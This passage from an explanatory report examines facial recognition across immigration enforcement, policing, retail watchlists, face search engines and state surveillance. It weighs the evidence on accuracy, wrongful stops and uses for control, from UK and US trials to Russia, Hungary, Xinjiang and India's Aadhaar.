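The Home Office first tried live facial recognition for immigration enforcement at Holyhead, a Welsh port with ferries to Ireland. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK POC of live facial recognition* reports that the cameras scanned about 7,500 faces in November 2025, with one arrest and no false alerts. The Detail's *Dublin-Holyhead facial recognition trial scans thousands but finds no matches* reports that all the trials up to February 2026 produced two alerts from more than 10,000 faces, while the watchlist grew from 1,942 people to 6,535. Officers arrested two people during the last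 exercise, although it produced no alerts, and the Home Office did not explain how facial recognition was involved.

These trials are too small to establish that the system is accurate. The true false-alert rate could be as high as one in 2,500 scans, more than 100 times the Met's, and still produce no false alerts in 7,500 scans. At the same threshold, the longer watchlist would make a false alert more than three times as likely for each passer-by.

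In October 2026, the Home Office published a policy that extends facial recognition from criminal cases to breaches of immigration rules that need not be crimes. The policy requires specific reasons for each watchlist and does not allow officers to act on an automated alert alone, according to the Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) reports that the department is considering cameras at transport hubs and public events. Tech Times UK's *UK Could Use Facial Recognition Cameras to Identify Visa Overstayers* (2026) adds that the targets could include people who have overstayed their visas.

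The Home Office's digital visa records have contained errors, and Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in the UK, warns that such errors could lead police to stop people who have done nothing wrong. If a record wrongly shows that someone has no right to be in the country, officers will stop them even when the camera has recognised them correctly. Better face matching would not reduce this risk, and the false alert rate would not include these mistakes.

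Immigration officers and Greater Manchester Police held their first joint operation on 25 and 26 November 2026 in Piccadilly Gardens, a busy square in Manchester. *How we resisted Immigration Enforcement and police using live facial recognition surveillance* (2026) gives the most detailed account. It was published by Right to Remain, a migrants' rights group whose members watched the operation and intervened in stops. The group is firmly opposed to such operations, but several of its observations are specific. Its members saw officers respond to an alert by stopping the wrong person, then stop someone else in a similar black puffer jacket. If the second person was the one on the watchlist, the mistake was the officers' rather than the software's, and it would not count as a false alert.

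The group estimated that the cameras could scan people at least 50 metres away, but the Home Office's signs stood right beside the vans. If so, many people could not have learned about the cameras in time to avoid them. Officers also stopped a young Black man who had walked past on a cold day with his hood up and his head down, which Right to Remain says they called suspicious. Looking at the ground is lawful, but doing so near a camera may attract officers' attention.

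On the first day, the observers saw several police stops and some arrests, but no immigration arrests. Some of the people stopped were on bail or had been released from prison on conditions, and the group says none had broken those conditions.

### Mobile Fortify, a face check on an officer's phone

US immigration officers can use a phone to search for a match to anyone's face, without a van or a watchlist. In June 2025, 404 Media revealed that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had an app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government photographs, including some taken at the border. It can return a name, date of birth, nationality and any deportation order. This is identification (1:N), although officers may describe it as checking that someone is who they say they are.

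ICE does not give people the chance to decline a face scan, according to an internal government document obtained by 404 Media. The document also states that the government can keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens. A lawsuit by the state of Illinois says officers had used the facial recognition app more than 100,000 times by January 2026.

No public error rate exists for these searches, but there is evidence of mistakes. An immigration officer testified in an Oregon case that the app had returned two different names for the same woman, so at least one must have been wrong. The app reportedly draws on about 200 million photographs. If a search covers them all, keeping false alarms to one in 100 searches requires a false match rate of about one in 20 billion comparisons. The Department of Homeland Security lists NEC as the supplier, and NEC's software does very well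 in NIST's tests. But those tests do not show how accurately it identifies a frightened or struggling person from a photograph taken at arm's length in the street.

A wrong answer is more dangerous when officers trust the app over other evidence. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said in 2025 that ICE had told the committee it treats a match as a "definitive" finding of someone's immigration status. He said an officer may then ignore even a birth certificate showing that the person is a US citizen. Detroit's rules, by contrast, bar police from arresting a suspect on a search result alone.

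### What do the arrests prove?

Police justify live facial recognition mainly by the arrests they have made with it. By April 2026, the Met had used it to make more than 2,100 arrests. Of the first 1,400 or so people arrested, the force had charged or cautioned more than 1,000. Over a quarter of the 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 involved violence against women and girls. In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), Rowley argues that policing will fail if officers cannot use technology to keep pace with criminals.

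These results are stronger evidence than a count of searches or alerts, but they do not show how many of the suspects the police would have found anyway, or how much later. Catching a man wanted for rape who has avoided arrest for two years is a clear success for the camera, unlike catching someone whom officers could have arrested at home the next morning. The Met could investigate this by leaving a random selection of eligible wanted people off its watchlists for a few months and comparing how many of each group it caught, though it would have to keep the most dangerous people on the lists.

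Officers' time also matters. If a dozen officers worked at each Croydon operation, each arrest took seven officer-hours at a rate of one every 35 minutes, not counting the time spent preparing the watchlist and dealing with the suspect afterwards. That could compare well with other ways of finding wanted people. The station trial did much worse. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that British Transport Police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces without making any arrests directly from facial recognition. The difference suggests that the choice of place and watchlist matters at least as much as the software.

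A correct alert also does not always mean the person has done something wrong. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking the rules that apply to them, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). An accuracy figure would count all 86 stops as successes. Supporters can reasonably say that the 79 stops without such an arrest still helped police supervise people who may be dangerous.

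Campaigners object to more than the technology's accuracy. Big Brother Watch compares the cameras to a police line-up that millions of Londoners may have joined without realising it. Carlo has argued that people may stay away from protests where the police are scanning faces. The High Court accepted that this risk could engage the rights to free expression and assembly, but had little evidence of how many people stay away. Counting them would be difficult because people who stay at home do not appear in any police record.

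Liberty, a human rights organisation, wants the law to ban live facial recognition unless there is a serious need and independent authorisation. Police could probably still use it to search for an escaped murderer, but they would find it much harder to justify months of regular scanning on a shopping street in case somebody on a long watchlist walked past.

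## How do businesses use faces?

Customers who pay with their face have chosen to enrol it. A supermarket that checks shoppers' faces against a watchlist may warn them only with a sign by the door, and anyone who objects has to shop elsewhere. Companies that run face search engines copy photographs from the web without asking, and most people in them never find out.

### Opening an account, paying and boarding a plane

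When a bank opens an account online by comparing a selfie with an identity document, the applicant knows about the check but can refuse it only if the bank accepts some other proof. In 2022, after protests, the US tax agency dropped a plan to require people who wanted an online account to send a selfie to the company ID.me, and let them talk to a member of staff by video instead.

A customer who is wrongly rejected can often try again or visit a branch, but a worker can lose their income. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in the UK, lost access to the app in 2021 after Uber decided that his selfies did not match his account. He claimed race discrimination, and Uber settled in 2024 before a tribunal could decide whether the software was biased. Even very accurate software will wrongly reject some workers if it checks them often. At a false non-match rate of 0.2%, about the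 best NIST has measured on mugshots, a worker checked once a day for 250 days has a 39% chance of being wrongly rejected at least once.

Shops are starting to offer payment by face. *Eftpos NZ launches biometric Victa terminals in rollout* (Bacudo, 2026) describes new card terminals in New Zealand that can read faces and palm veins for payments, age checks and proof of identity. If the customer first enters a phone number, the system only has to compare their face with one enrolled record. Otherwise, it has to search everyone who has enrolled, and a false match charges the wrong person. Customers can still refuse by paying with a card, as long as shops still accept them.

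The face check at airport boarding in the United States is a small search, although it looks like verification. Customs and Border Protection assembles a gallery of passport and visa photographs of the people booked on a flight, and the system compares each passenger's face at the gate with the photographs in that gallery. With 300 passengers and a false match rate (FMR) of one in a million, a stranger would match somebody in the gallery about once in 3,300 attempts. If the system finds no match, the passenger shows a passport to the gate staff. US citizens can ask for the passport check instead of the face check, but a rule in force since December 2025 requires most foreigners to be photographed.

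### How a shop's watchlist works

Retailers use live facial recognition much as the police do, except that shop staff decide who goes on the watchlist, and they do not need approval from a court or the police. After an incident, a manager picks a picture of the person from the shop's cameras and adds them to the list with a note of what they are accused of doing.

The table compares the rules at two New Zealand retailers, the supermarket group Foodstuffs North Island and the hardware chain Bunnings. The rules for Foodstuffs' 2024 trial come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* and the law firm Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future*. Bunnings' rules come from its own page, *Facial recognition technology* (2026).

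| | Foodstuffs North Island trial | Bunnings New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes on the list | People who have done serious harm, particularly violence | People who have been violent, threatening or intimidating, harassed someone, or taken part in high-value theft or organised crime |
| Who cannot | Under-18s and vulnerable people | Under-18s and vulnerable people |
| How long an entry lasts | Two years | 6 to 24 months, depending on the incident |
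| Which shops use it | Only the shop that made it | All the chain's shops on the same island |
| Who checks an alert | Two trained staff | Two trained staff and a store leader, who must all agree |
| When the system deletes other customers' images | Within a minute | Within 10 seconds |

Sharing a list stops offenders from moving to the next branch, but it also raises the number of false alerts. At an FMR of one in a million, a shop with 100 names on its list would wrongly flag one innocent visitor in 10,000. If a national chain pooled 30,000 names, each of its shops would wrongly flag about one in 34. In Britain, the main supplier, Facewatch, can pass an entry to other companies' shops nearby, so a person accused in one shop can be flagged in another.

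Excluding children also has a drawback. Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores* reports that a sister company on the South Island left teenagers out of its own trial, although it considers them the worst repeat offenders.

People on the Bunnings list can ask in writing to be removed, and the company aims to answer within 30 days. If they are dissatisfied, they can complain to the Privacy Commissioner. This process works best for people who know why staff stopped them. Someone staff have mistaken for another customer has no entry to correct, and may have to hand over more personal data to prove that.

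Some watchlists have little to do with crime. In 2022, security staff at Radio City Music Hall in New York turned away Kelly Conlon, a lawyer who had come to a Christmas show with her daughter's Girl Scout troop. Conlon was not working on her firm's case against the venue's owner, but the owner had barred every lawyer from firms that were suing it, and its cameras recognised her. William Page of Birmingham Law School notes on the media law blog Inforrm that British shops can use the technology against "unlawful" acts, which include civil wrongs as well as crimes. Some retailers have disclosed that they list "troublemakers".

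### The US case against Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused it of failing to protect customers from the system's mistakes. According to the FTC, Rite Aid built a database of tens of thousands of pictures, many of them poor-quality images from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The FTC also said the company did not ask its suppliers whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, or track false alerts.

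Rite Aid's system produced thousands of false matches. Some were with people whom the company had enrolled thousands of miles away, and sometimes the software reported the same enrolled person at dozens of shops across the country. A manager who noticed that pattern should have suspected the enrolled picture, although an offender could conceivably travel that far. In response to matches, staff followed customers, searched them, ordered them out, called the police and accused them of theft in front of their families. False matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the cameras and discouraged employees from mentioning them.

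The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the pictures and any algorithms developed from them, and tell its suppliers to do the same. WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years* reports that the company said it disagreed with the allegations, and no court ruled on them. Rite Aid closed its remaining shops in October 2025, before the ban was due to end.

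### False accusations in British shops

Facial recognition is spreading quickly in British shops. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s ramps up facial recognition rollout to tackle shoplifting* (2026) reports that the supermarket had it in 55 shops by July 2026 and planned to add up to 150 more before Christmas. Tesco plans to use retrospective searches in more than 3,000 shops, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026). Retrospective searches send no alert when someone walks in, so customers have even less chance of noticing a mistake.

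Three members of staff approached Warren Rajah while he was shopping at a Sainsbury's in south London. One looked back and forth between her phone and his face, and then they took his shopping and told him to leave. SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the facial recognition system had flagged somebody else and the staff had picked the wrong man. Rajah had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to prove he was not on the watchlist. Sainsbury's apologised and offered him a £75 voucher.

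The fault can also lie in the watchlist. In April 2025, staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told Byron Long, 66, that he was barred for stealing goods worth £75 on his last visit. CCTV showed that he had paid for a £7 packet of cat treats. The software may well have recognised him correctly. Facewatch blamed human error, and Biometric Update's *Human error blamed for false accusation at retailer using facial recognition* identifies watchlist management as a weakness. According to Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026), a former security guard has alleged that shops enrolled innocent people out of malice.

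In June 2026, Sports Direct managers told a woman that the system had listed her as having stolen shoes the year before, according to Big Brother Watch's *Sports Direct facial recognition error wrongly flags innocent woman as a thief* (2026). In August, staff at another Sainsbury's ordered Matt Arnold to leave, although he had scanned his purchases and his loyalty card. Retail Customer Experience's *UK supermarket pauses facial recognition system after customer wrongly accused* (2026) says the company again blamed its staff and suspended the system at that shop.

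Facewatch claims to be 99.98% accurate. It sent more than 50,000 alerts in March 2026, according to Retail Systems' *Retailers’ AI facial recognition technology ‘falsely accusing’ shoppers of theft*. If 99.98% is the share of alerts that show the right person, about ten of those alerts were wrong. If it is the share of innocent shoppers whom the software ignores, scanning ten million of them would produce 2,000 false alerts. The figure measures only the software, so it doesn't cover the cases of Rajah and Long, whose trouble came from the staff and the records. Big Brother Watch had heard from 21 wrongly flagged people in a year, so there were at least that many, but an error rate can't be calculated from that count.

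### The New Zealand supermarket trial

The best public evidence on whether watchlists prevent violence comes from New Zealand. Foodstuffs North Island ran live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets between 8 February and 7 September 2024, while the Privacy Commissioner monitored its use. The company had used the technology since at least 2018 but could not show the Commissioner that it improved safety.

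The cameras made about 226 million scans and gave 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208. That leaves 534 unconfirmed, or one for every 423,000 scans. But the scans came to more than 42,000 per shop per day, so the system must have scanned each customer many times. If an average visit produced ten scans, there was one unconfirmed alert for every 42,000 visits.

Foodstuffs raised its match threshold from 90% to 92.5% after two misidentifications. The percentage is probably just a similarity score, although the Commissioner's office describes it as the likelihood that the images match. It cannot be a likelihood in the ordinary sense, because if every alert had had at least a 90% chance of being right, staff should have confirmed about 1,570 of them, and they confirmed fewer. Some of the shortfall may be due to alerts that nobody followed up.

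Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, estimated that the cameras had cut serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 incidents. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* attributes about half of this reduction to staff approaching known offenders and the rest to offenders staying away. Scarlatti also found that staff had approached the wrong person nine times, and in two of those cases told the person to leave.

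Mary Sagen, a critic of the technology who read the Commissioner's full report, writes in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* that the evaluators had meant to compare the 25 shops with others that had no facial recognition. The comparison shops lost interest and reported less and less, so the evaluators relied on changes over time instead. Nobody had chosen the shops at random either. The 16% is therefore open to much the same doubts as the fall in crime that the Met reported in Croydon.

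Foodstuffs first announced that the trial had prevented 130 incidents of assault and abuse. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* pointed out that the company had recorded only 130 such incidents in all 320 of its North Island shops over an earlier six months. The final estimate of 100 incidents may be so large because it uses a wider definition that includes disorderly conduct. The wider definition also means that most of the 100 incidents were not assaults. The company counted 40 assaults in the whole chain from July to September 2024, and at that rate an average group of 25 shops would have had about six in half a year.

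The number of mistakes is also uncertain. Foodstuffs said it had been right more than 98% of the time. Staff approached the person in about half of the 1,742 cases, so nine errors are roughly one in every 97 approaches. Sagen counts up to 13 cases where staff skipped the checks or stopped the wrong person, and another 104 with notes too poor to judge. Many of the 104 were probably correct. The shops kept no record of ethnicity, so nobody can say whether Māori and Pacific customers experienced more of the errors. The supplier had not trained its software on New Zealand's population.

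A Māori woman in Rotorua was among the people wrongly told to leave, although she had shown identification to the staff. RNZ's *Privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology* (2025) covers her case, which she took to the Human Rights Review Tribunal.

### Are the mistakes a price worth paying?

On Scarlatti's figures, the trial prevented about 11 incidents for every person staff wrongly approached. That is a respectable result if the incidents were assaults on shop workers, but less so if they were mostly shouting. The Commissioner concluded that the trial had reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence, and was lawful because its safeguards limited the intrusion.

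A mistake at a supermarket is more serious than one at a casino. Each week, 95% of New Zealanders use a shop owned by one of the two main grocery companies, so a person barred by one of them may have nowhere else convenient to buy food. The trial limited the harm by keeping each list within a single shop, a safeguard that a chain-wide list would remove.

Facial recognition also cannot warn staff about people they have not already enrolled. Bunnings recorded 697 threatening incidents in New Zealand last year, including 32 physical assaults, and repeat offenders were involved in 34% of the incidents. If the cameras had stopped every repeat offender at the door, about 460 incidents would still have happened. More guards might deter first-time offenders as well. In a survey that Sagen quotes from the Commissioner's report, most people said they preferred more security staff to facial recognition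 in principle, but the trial did not test that alternative.

The public seems willing to accept the cameras anyway. In a survey for the trial, 79% of respondents approved of them in shops even if they reduced harm by less than 1%. It is easier to approve of the cameras if you have never had a guard take your shopping away. The evaluators thought the system probably made false approaches more likely because staff approached more people.

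### The Bunnings decision in Australia

Bunnings scanned customers' faces in 62 Australian shops between November 2018 and November 2021. In 2024 the Privacy Commissioner ruled that the company had broken privacy law. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the objections: customers had not consented, the signs were unclear or missing, staff lacked training, the company had no clear policy, and scanning everybody went further than the problem required.

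Bunnings took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which overturned part of the ruling on 4 February 2026. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* explains that the tribunal agreed Bunnings had collected sensitive information about every visitor, even though the system discarded an unmatched template after about four milliseconds. But the law allows a business to do this without consent if it reasonably believes it necessary to deal with suspected crime or a serious threat to safety. The tribunal accepted that repeat offenders caused much of the violence and theft, that the cameras had reduced theft, and that less intrusive measures had not been enough. The *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*, from the regulator OAIC, adds that the tribunal considered that offenders could use the axes, drills and screwdrivers on the shelves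 as weapons.

The legal test depends on what Bunnings reasonably believed, which is easier to satisfy than having to prove that the cameras prevent violence. The tribunal did uphold the findings that Bunnings had not properly informed its customers and did not have adequate policies. Bunnings had argued that describing the system in its privacy policy would tip off offenders. The tribunal thought the description might deter them, and the New Zealand estimate that half the benefit came from deterrence supports that view.

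The Commissioner did not appeal but warned other retailers not to treat the decision as a "green light". A separate case about the discount chain Kmart is due to be heard in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Bunnings announced in December 2026 that it would bring the cameras back, starting in South Australia in February and reaching most of its Australian shops during 2027. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) quotes Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, who fears that employers could use the same cameras to time workers' toilet breaks. Bunnings says on its New Zealand page that it does not monitor staff this way.

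### Search engines for faces

Shops can only search for people they have enrolled, but Clearview AI, an American company, and PimEyes, which began in Poland, have enrolled faces from much of the internet. Their programs download pictures from public web pages, make a template of each face and store it with the address of the page. A user uploads a photograph and gets back the most similar faces, with links. The pictures don't need to be labelled with names, because one of the linked pages, such as a staff profile or a local news story, usually names the person. A single named photograph can therefore identify someone in all the others, including those that friends posted and those in which they are in the background.

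Clearview says it holds more than 50 billion images. If each showed a different person, a search would still return about ten strangers on average, even at an extremely strict false match rate of one in five billion. Users can follow the links in the results to check a match against other facts, but may trust a lookalike's name if they are in a hurry.

The two companies differ mainly in their customers. Clearview sells to police and other government agencies, such as the force in West Fargo whose search led to the arrest of Angela Lipps. It used to let private companies try the service too. In 2022, to settle an ACLU lawsuit under an Illinois biometric privacy law, it agreed not to offer its database to most businesses and private individuals anywhere in the United States. PimEyes is open to anybody, and subscribers can see the links. It tells customers to search only for themselves, but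 a stalker can upload somebody else's picture just as easily.

European regulators have imposed large fines on Clearview with little visible effect. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete their residents' data. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the European Union and says EU law does not apply to it. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb said the company was ignoring the fines and filed a criminal complaint in Austria, hoping to hold its managers personally responsible.

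Britain's ICO fined Clearview £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. In October 2025, a higher tribunal ruled that British data protection law did apply and sent the case back.

American lawsuits have changed more, but they have not stopped Clearview from scraping photographs. A class action over the practice ended in 2025 with a settlement that gives the people affected a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million at the time. They will receive more if Clearview does well, so they now have a financial interest in the database they objected to.

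PimEyes has faced milder consequences. A German state regulator opened proceedings against it in 2022, after a new owner had moved the company outside the EU. People can ask either company to leave them out of its results, but they have to send a photograph so that the software can recognise and suppress their face. Opting out doesn't remove the original pictures from the web, so other search engines can still copy them.

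### Doorbells and smart glasses

Google's Nest cameras have been able to recognise familiar visitors for years, and Amazon added a similar feature to its Ring doorbells in the United States in December 2025. The owner labels the faces of family and friends, and the doorbell then announces who has arrived. The owner chooses to turn the feature on, but the camera must also scan the faces of people who made no such choice, such as a postman, to check whether they are on the list. Amazon did not release the feature in Illinois, Texas or the city of Portland, Oregon, where biometrics laws are stricter.

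Camera glasses can be used to identify people wherever the wearer goes. In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from a pair of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to a computer, which picked out faces and searched for them on PimEyes. A language model read the linked pages to find a name, and a people-search website often supplied an address. The students did not release their program, but every part of it was already on sale. The glasses had no facial recognition, so manufacturers cannot prevent this use by leaving it out.

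The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning a facial recognition feature for its glasses, called Name Tag, and was weighing whether it should recognise only the wearer's contacts or also strangers with public Instagram accounts. The second version would identify people who had agreed to share photographs but not to be recognised by strangers. Meta's glasses show a small light while recording, which is meant to warn the people in front of them. In 2025, 404 Media found a hobbyist who would disable the light for $60.

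## Can face recognition become a means of control?

Most of the harm described so far came from mistakes by software, shop staff or detectives. But even software that never made a mistake could let a government identify everyone who went to a protest, a mosque or a clinic. Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger made an influential version of this argument in a 2018 essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*. People show their faces in public, and governments already have named photographs and cameras in place, so they can follow someone cheaply and without their cooperation.

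### Does the argument hold?

Covering the face gives limited protection, because the best algorithms still recognise most people in a mask and a state can outlaw face coverings. In Hungary, covering one's face at a demonstration can lead to up to a year in prison, according to Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025). Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) reports that software that recognises people by their walk works even when their faces are covered, and from further away than facial recognition.

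Most adults in countries with passports or identity cards have a photograph on file under their name. A foreign visitor may not, but software can still match an unknown face from one camera to the next until the person shows a ticket or a bank card that can identify them.

The claim about cameras is weaker, because cameras are of little use for tracking unless one system can search many of them. Moscow has such a system, which had live facial recognition on about 3,000 cameras in September 2017 and on all 175,000 three years later, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In Britain, the police own few of the cameras in public places and get most footage from councils and businesses, according to the surveillance camera commissioner's *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (Webster, 2026). This slows tracking, but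 councils can remove that administrative obstacle. Liberty describes a plan by the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham to make 500 existing cameras searchable by face.

The claim about cost depends on accuracy. Suppose a city has 10 million residents who each pass 20 cameras a day. The system would make 200 million templates a day. At one kilobyte each, a year's templates would take up 73 terabytes, which fits on a handful of hard drives. To reconstruct one woman's day, an investigator would search all 200 million templates from that day. The table is based on the assumption that the software finds 90% of her 20 appearances.

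| False match rate (FMR) | Correct sightings | False sightings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 18 | 200 |
| 1 in 100 million | 18 | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 18 | 0.2 |

At the highest false match rate, most of the sightings on the investigator's list are of other people, while at the lowest, the list is a nearly complete record of her movements. Real systems will do less well because street cameras produce worse pictures than a passport office, although an investigator can discard sightings that would have required her to cross the city in a minute. The cameras and computers are expensive, but once a city has bought them, following one more person costs almost nothing.

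Better accuracy helps people who need to pass a face check to collect food or start work, so it does not always make face recognition more dangerous. A state can also frighten people with poor software, because anyone who doesn't know how well it works has to assume that it works well.

### A cardboard figure on the Moscow metro

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist who faced prison for taking part in peaceful protests. Russian law allows one person to demonstrate without telling the authorities, unless the person uses a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the police decided that the figure was one. Their anti-extremism unit found pictures of Glukhin on the messaging service Telegram and had his name and address within three days. Officers arrested him at a metro station on 30 August. He says they told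 him that the metro's cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283.

In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights of Glukhin, a peaceful demonstrator, to private life and free expression. No police document in the case mentioned facial recognition, but the court accepted that the police had used it, partly because the government did not deny this and nothing else explained how they had identified him so quickly. The judges called the technology highly intrusive and saw no pressing need to use it against a peaceful demonstrator. Cocito (2024) explains in *Glukhin v. Russia* that they did not rule out police use of it, but required detailed rules and strong safeguards. The judgment has had little force in Russia, which left the European Convention on Human Rights in September 2022.

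The court also quoted a 2022 report by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights project, on people whom police detained after a protest rather than at it. OVD-Info counted 219 such cases in 2018, usually one or two for each event, and found that the practice became widespread from 2020. Police took people from workplaces, university classes and, in one case, a school lesson. Police reports typically said only that an officer had "identified" the person. OVD-Info inferred the use of facial recognition from the number of unknown people the police had traced and from officers' own remarks. This inference rests on indirect evidence and may be wrong in an individual case, but the whole pattern is hard to explain another way.

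Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and reported in 2023 that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. Officers had also used metro cameras to stop people on their way to a demonstration. The authorities have a year to bring the most common protest charge, so a demonstrator who gets home safely may still have to worry for months, which adds to the deterrent.

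### Hungary's ban on Pride

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that break a 2021 law against showing children material that promotes homosexuality or gender change. The ban was obviously aimed at Budapest Pride. The act, published in the official gazette Magyar Közlöny as *2025. évi III. törvény* (2025), makes it a petty offence to stay at such an assembly after police at the scene have said that it is banned. The fine can reach €500, and offenders cannot do community service instead. The act also lets the authorities use face recognition to identify an unknown suspect in any petty offence.

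To identify a marcher, police send a picture from any source to a system run by the Ministry of Energy. The system returns the five closest matches, and the police choose a suspect from them. If the marcher is not in the register, all five will be innocent, unless the system requires a minimum degree of similarity. Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee report that the authorities refused to disclose the software's accuracy, and that the police said they kept no figures on wrong identifications.

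The police banned the 2025 Budapest Pride march, but the city held it as a municipal event and a record crowd came. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a European group that supports civil society organisations, says that people saw facial recognition vans there and at the smaller Pride march in Pécs. The police announced that they would not pursue the Budapest marchers, but they treated the Pécs organiser as a criminal suspect and recommended that prosecutors charge him. None of these accounts describes a marcher fined because of a face search. The Hungarian case is therefore better evidence of a threat to use facial recognition against protesters than of its actual use.

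### Dress rules in Iran

A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones, cameras and a phone app to find women who did not wear a headscarf. In *Iran is using drones and apps to catch women*, Tawfeeq lists facial recognition among the methods. The clearest example is the entrance gate of Amirkabir University in Tehran, where the authorities installed facial recognition to pick out women without a hijab, according to AccessWDUN (2025).

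The Nazer app relies on number plates instead. Users report an uncovered woman in a car, taxi or ambulance and enter the plate, time and place, and the police can then contact the vehicle's owner. In 2022 an Iranian official said the government planned to use face recognition on public transport too. That plan is not evidence of a working system, and much of the enforcement the mission documented relied on number plates and informers.

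### Xinjiang

China's surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang is the most extensive known case of face recognition being used for control. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that officials there used and showed how it sent data to a central police system. The system combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and electricity meters, and picked out people for officers to investigate. Some of the behaviour it flagged was legal, such as often leaving home by the back door.

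In the same year, the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found an unprotected database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese face recognition company. It held the names, identity numbers and photographs of about 2.5 million people, mostly in Xinjiang, and 6.7 million locations recorded in 24 hours. These records resemble the diary of movements in the invented example. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China had committed serious violations in Xinjiang and that its detention of Uyghurs may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects these findings and describes its measures as counter-terrorism.

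Some Chinese police have also used software that guesses whether a face is Uyghur. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had run such a check 500,000 times in a month. This is face analysis rather than recognition, but it can still direct police attention to a whole minority.

The evidence shows that the systems existed and what they recorded, but not how many people China detained because of a face match. Identity cards, phones and neighbours' reports fed the same police system, so face recognition may have been decisive in some cases and unnecessary in others.

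### When a face check decides who gets food

At a Xinjiang checkpoint, authorities use the same system to track people and to decide whether they may pass. This second form of control, gatekeeping, does not require a network of street cameras, because people have to present their faces to get something they need. It can do serious harm even when the government running it means well.

The largest example is Aadhaar, India's identity system, which gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and photograph. More than 1.3 billion people have one. For years, many welfare recipients had to scan a finger to collect subsidised grain, but the scans often failed for manual workers and old people with worn fingertips. The authority that runs Aadhaar announced face checks in 2018, partly as an alternative for them, and had counted two billion such checks by August 2025.

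Face recognition began as a fallback, but some schemes now require it. In July 2025 the government made a face match compulsory for pregnant women, new mothers and the parents of small children who collect food rations from village childcare centres. A worker photographs the recipient with a phone, and an app compares the picture with the one stored at registration. Workers have complained of old phones and poor connections. Registration also requires a code sent to a mobile number, which may belong to a husband who works in another city.

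The best figures on failure and exclusion come from older checks, which mostly used fingerprints. In 2018 the head of the Aadhaar authority told India's Supreme Court that 12% of authentication attempts for government services failed. Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar reported in 2020 on a randomised trial of compulsory checks at grain shops in the state of Jharkhand. The checks did not reduce theft and fraud on average, and recipients who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received 10% less. Face checks avoid the problem of worn fingertips, but they don't help families whose cards are unlinked.

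In 2017 the authority told agencies that when a check failed they should try another biometric, a code sent by phone or a manual check, and not turn anyone away. The Supreme Court upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare the following year, on the understanding that nobody would lose benefits over a failed check. But the person at the counter has to offer these alternatives, and may not know about them or may fear being accused of fraud. If a scheme with 10 million recipients wrongly rejected 1% of them each month, even after retries, and the alternatives worked for 95% of those, 5,000 people a month would still go home without food.

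Better software would reduce that number, but it would not help someone whose record an official had cancelled, because the system would recognise them correctly and still refuse them.

### How Hungary's face register grew

People often give a photograph for one purpose and later find that the state uses it for another, a process known as function creep. Hungary's national face register is a clear example. It contains templates made from the photographs on official documents such as identity cards, and the law has widened the reasons for searching it in three steps:

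- In 2015, police could search it in criminal investigations.
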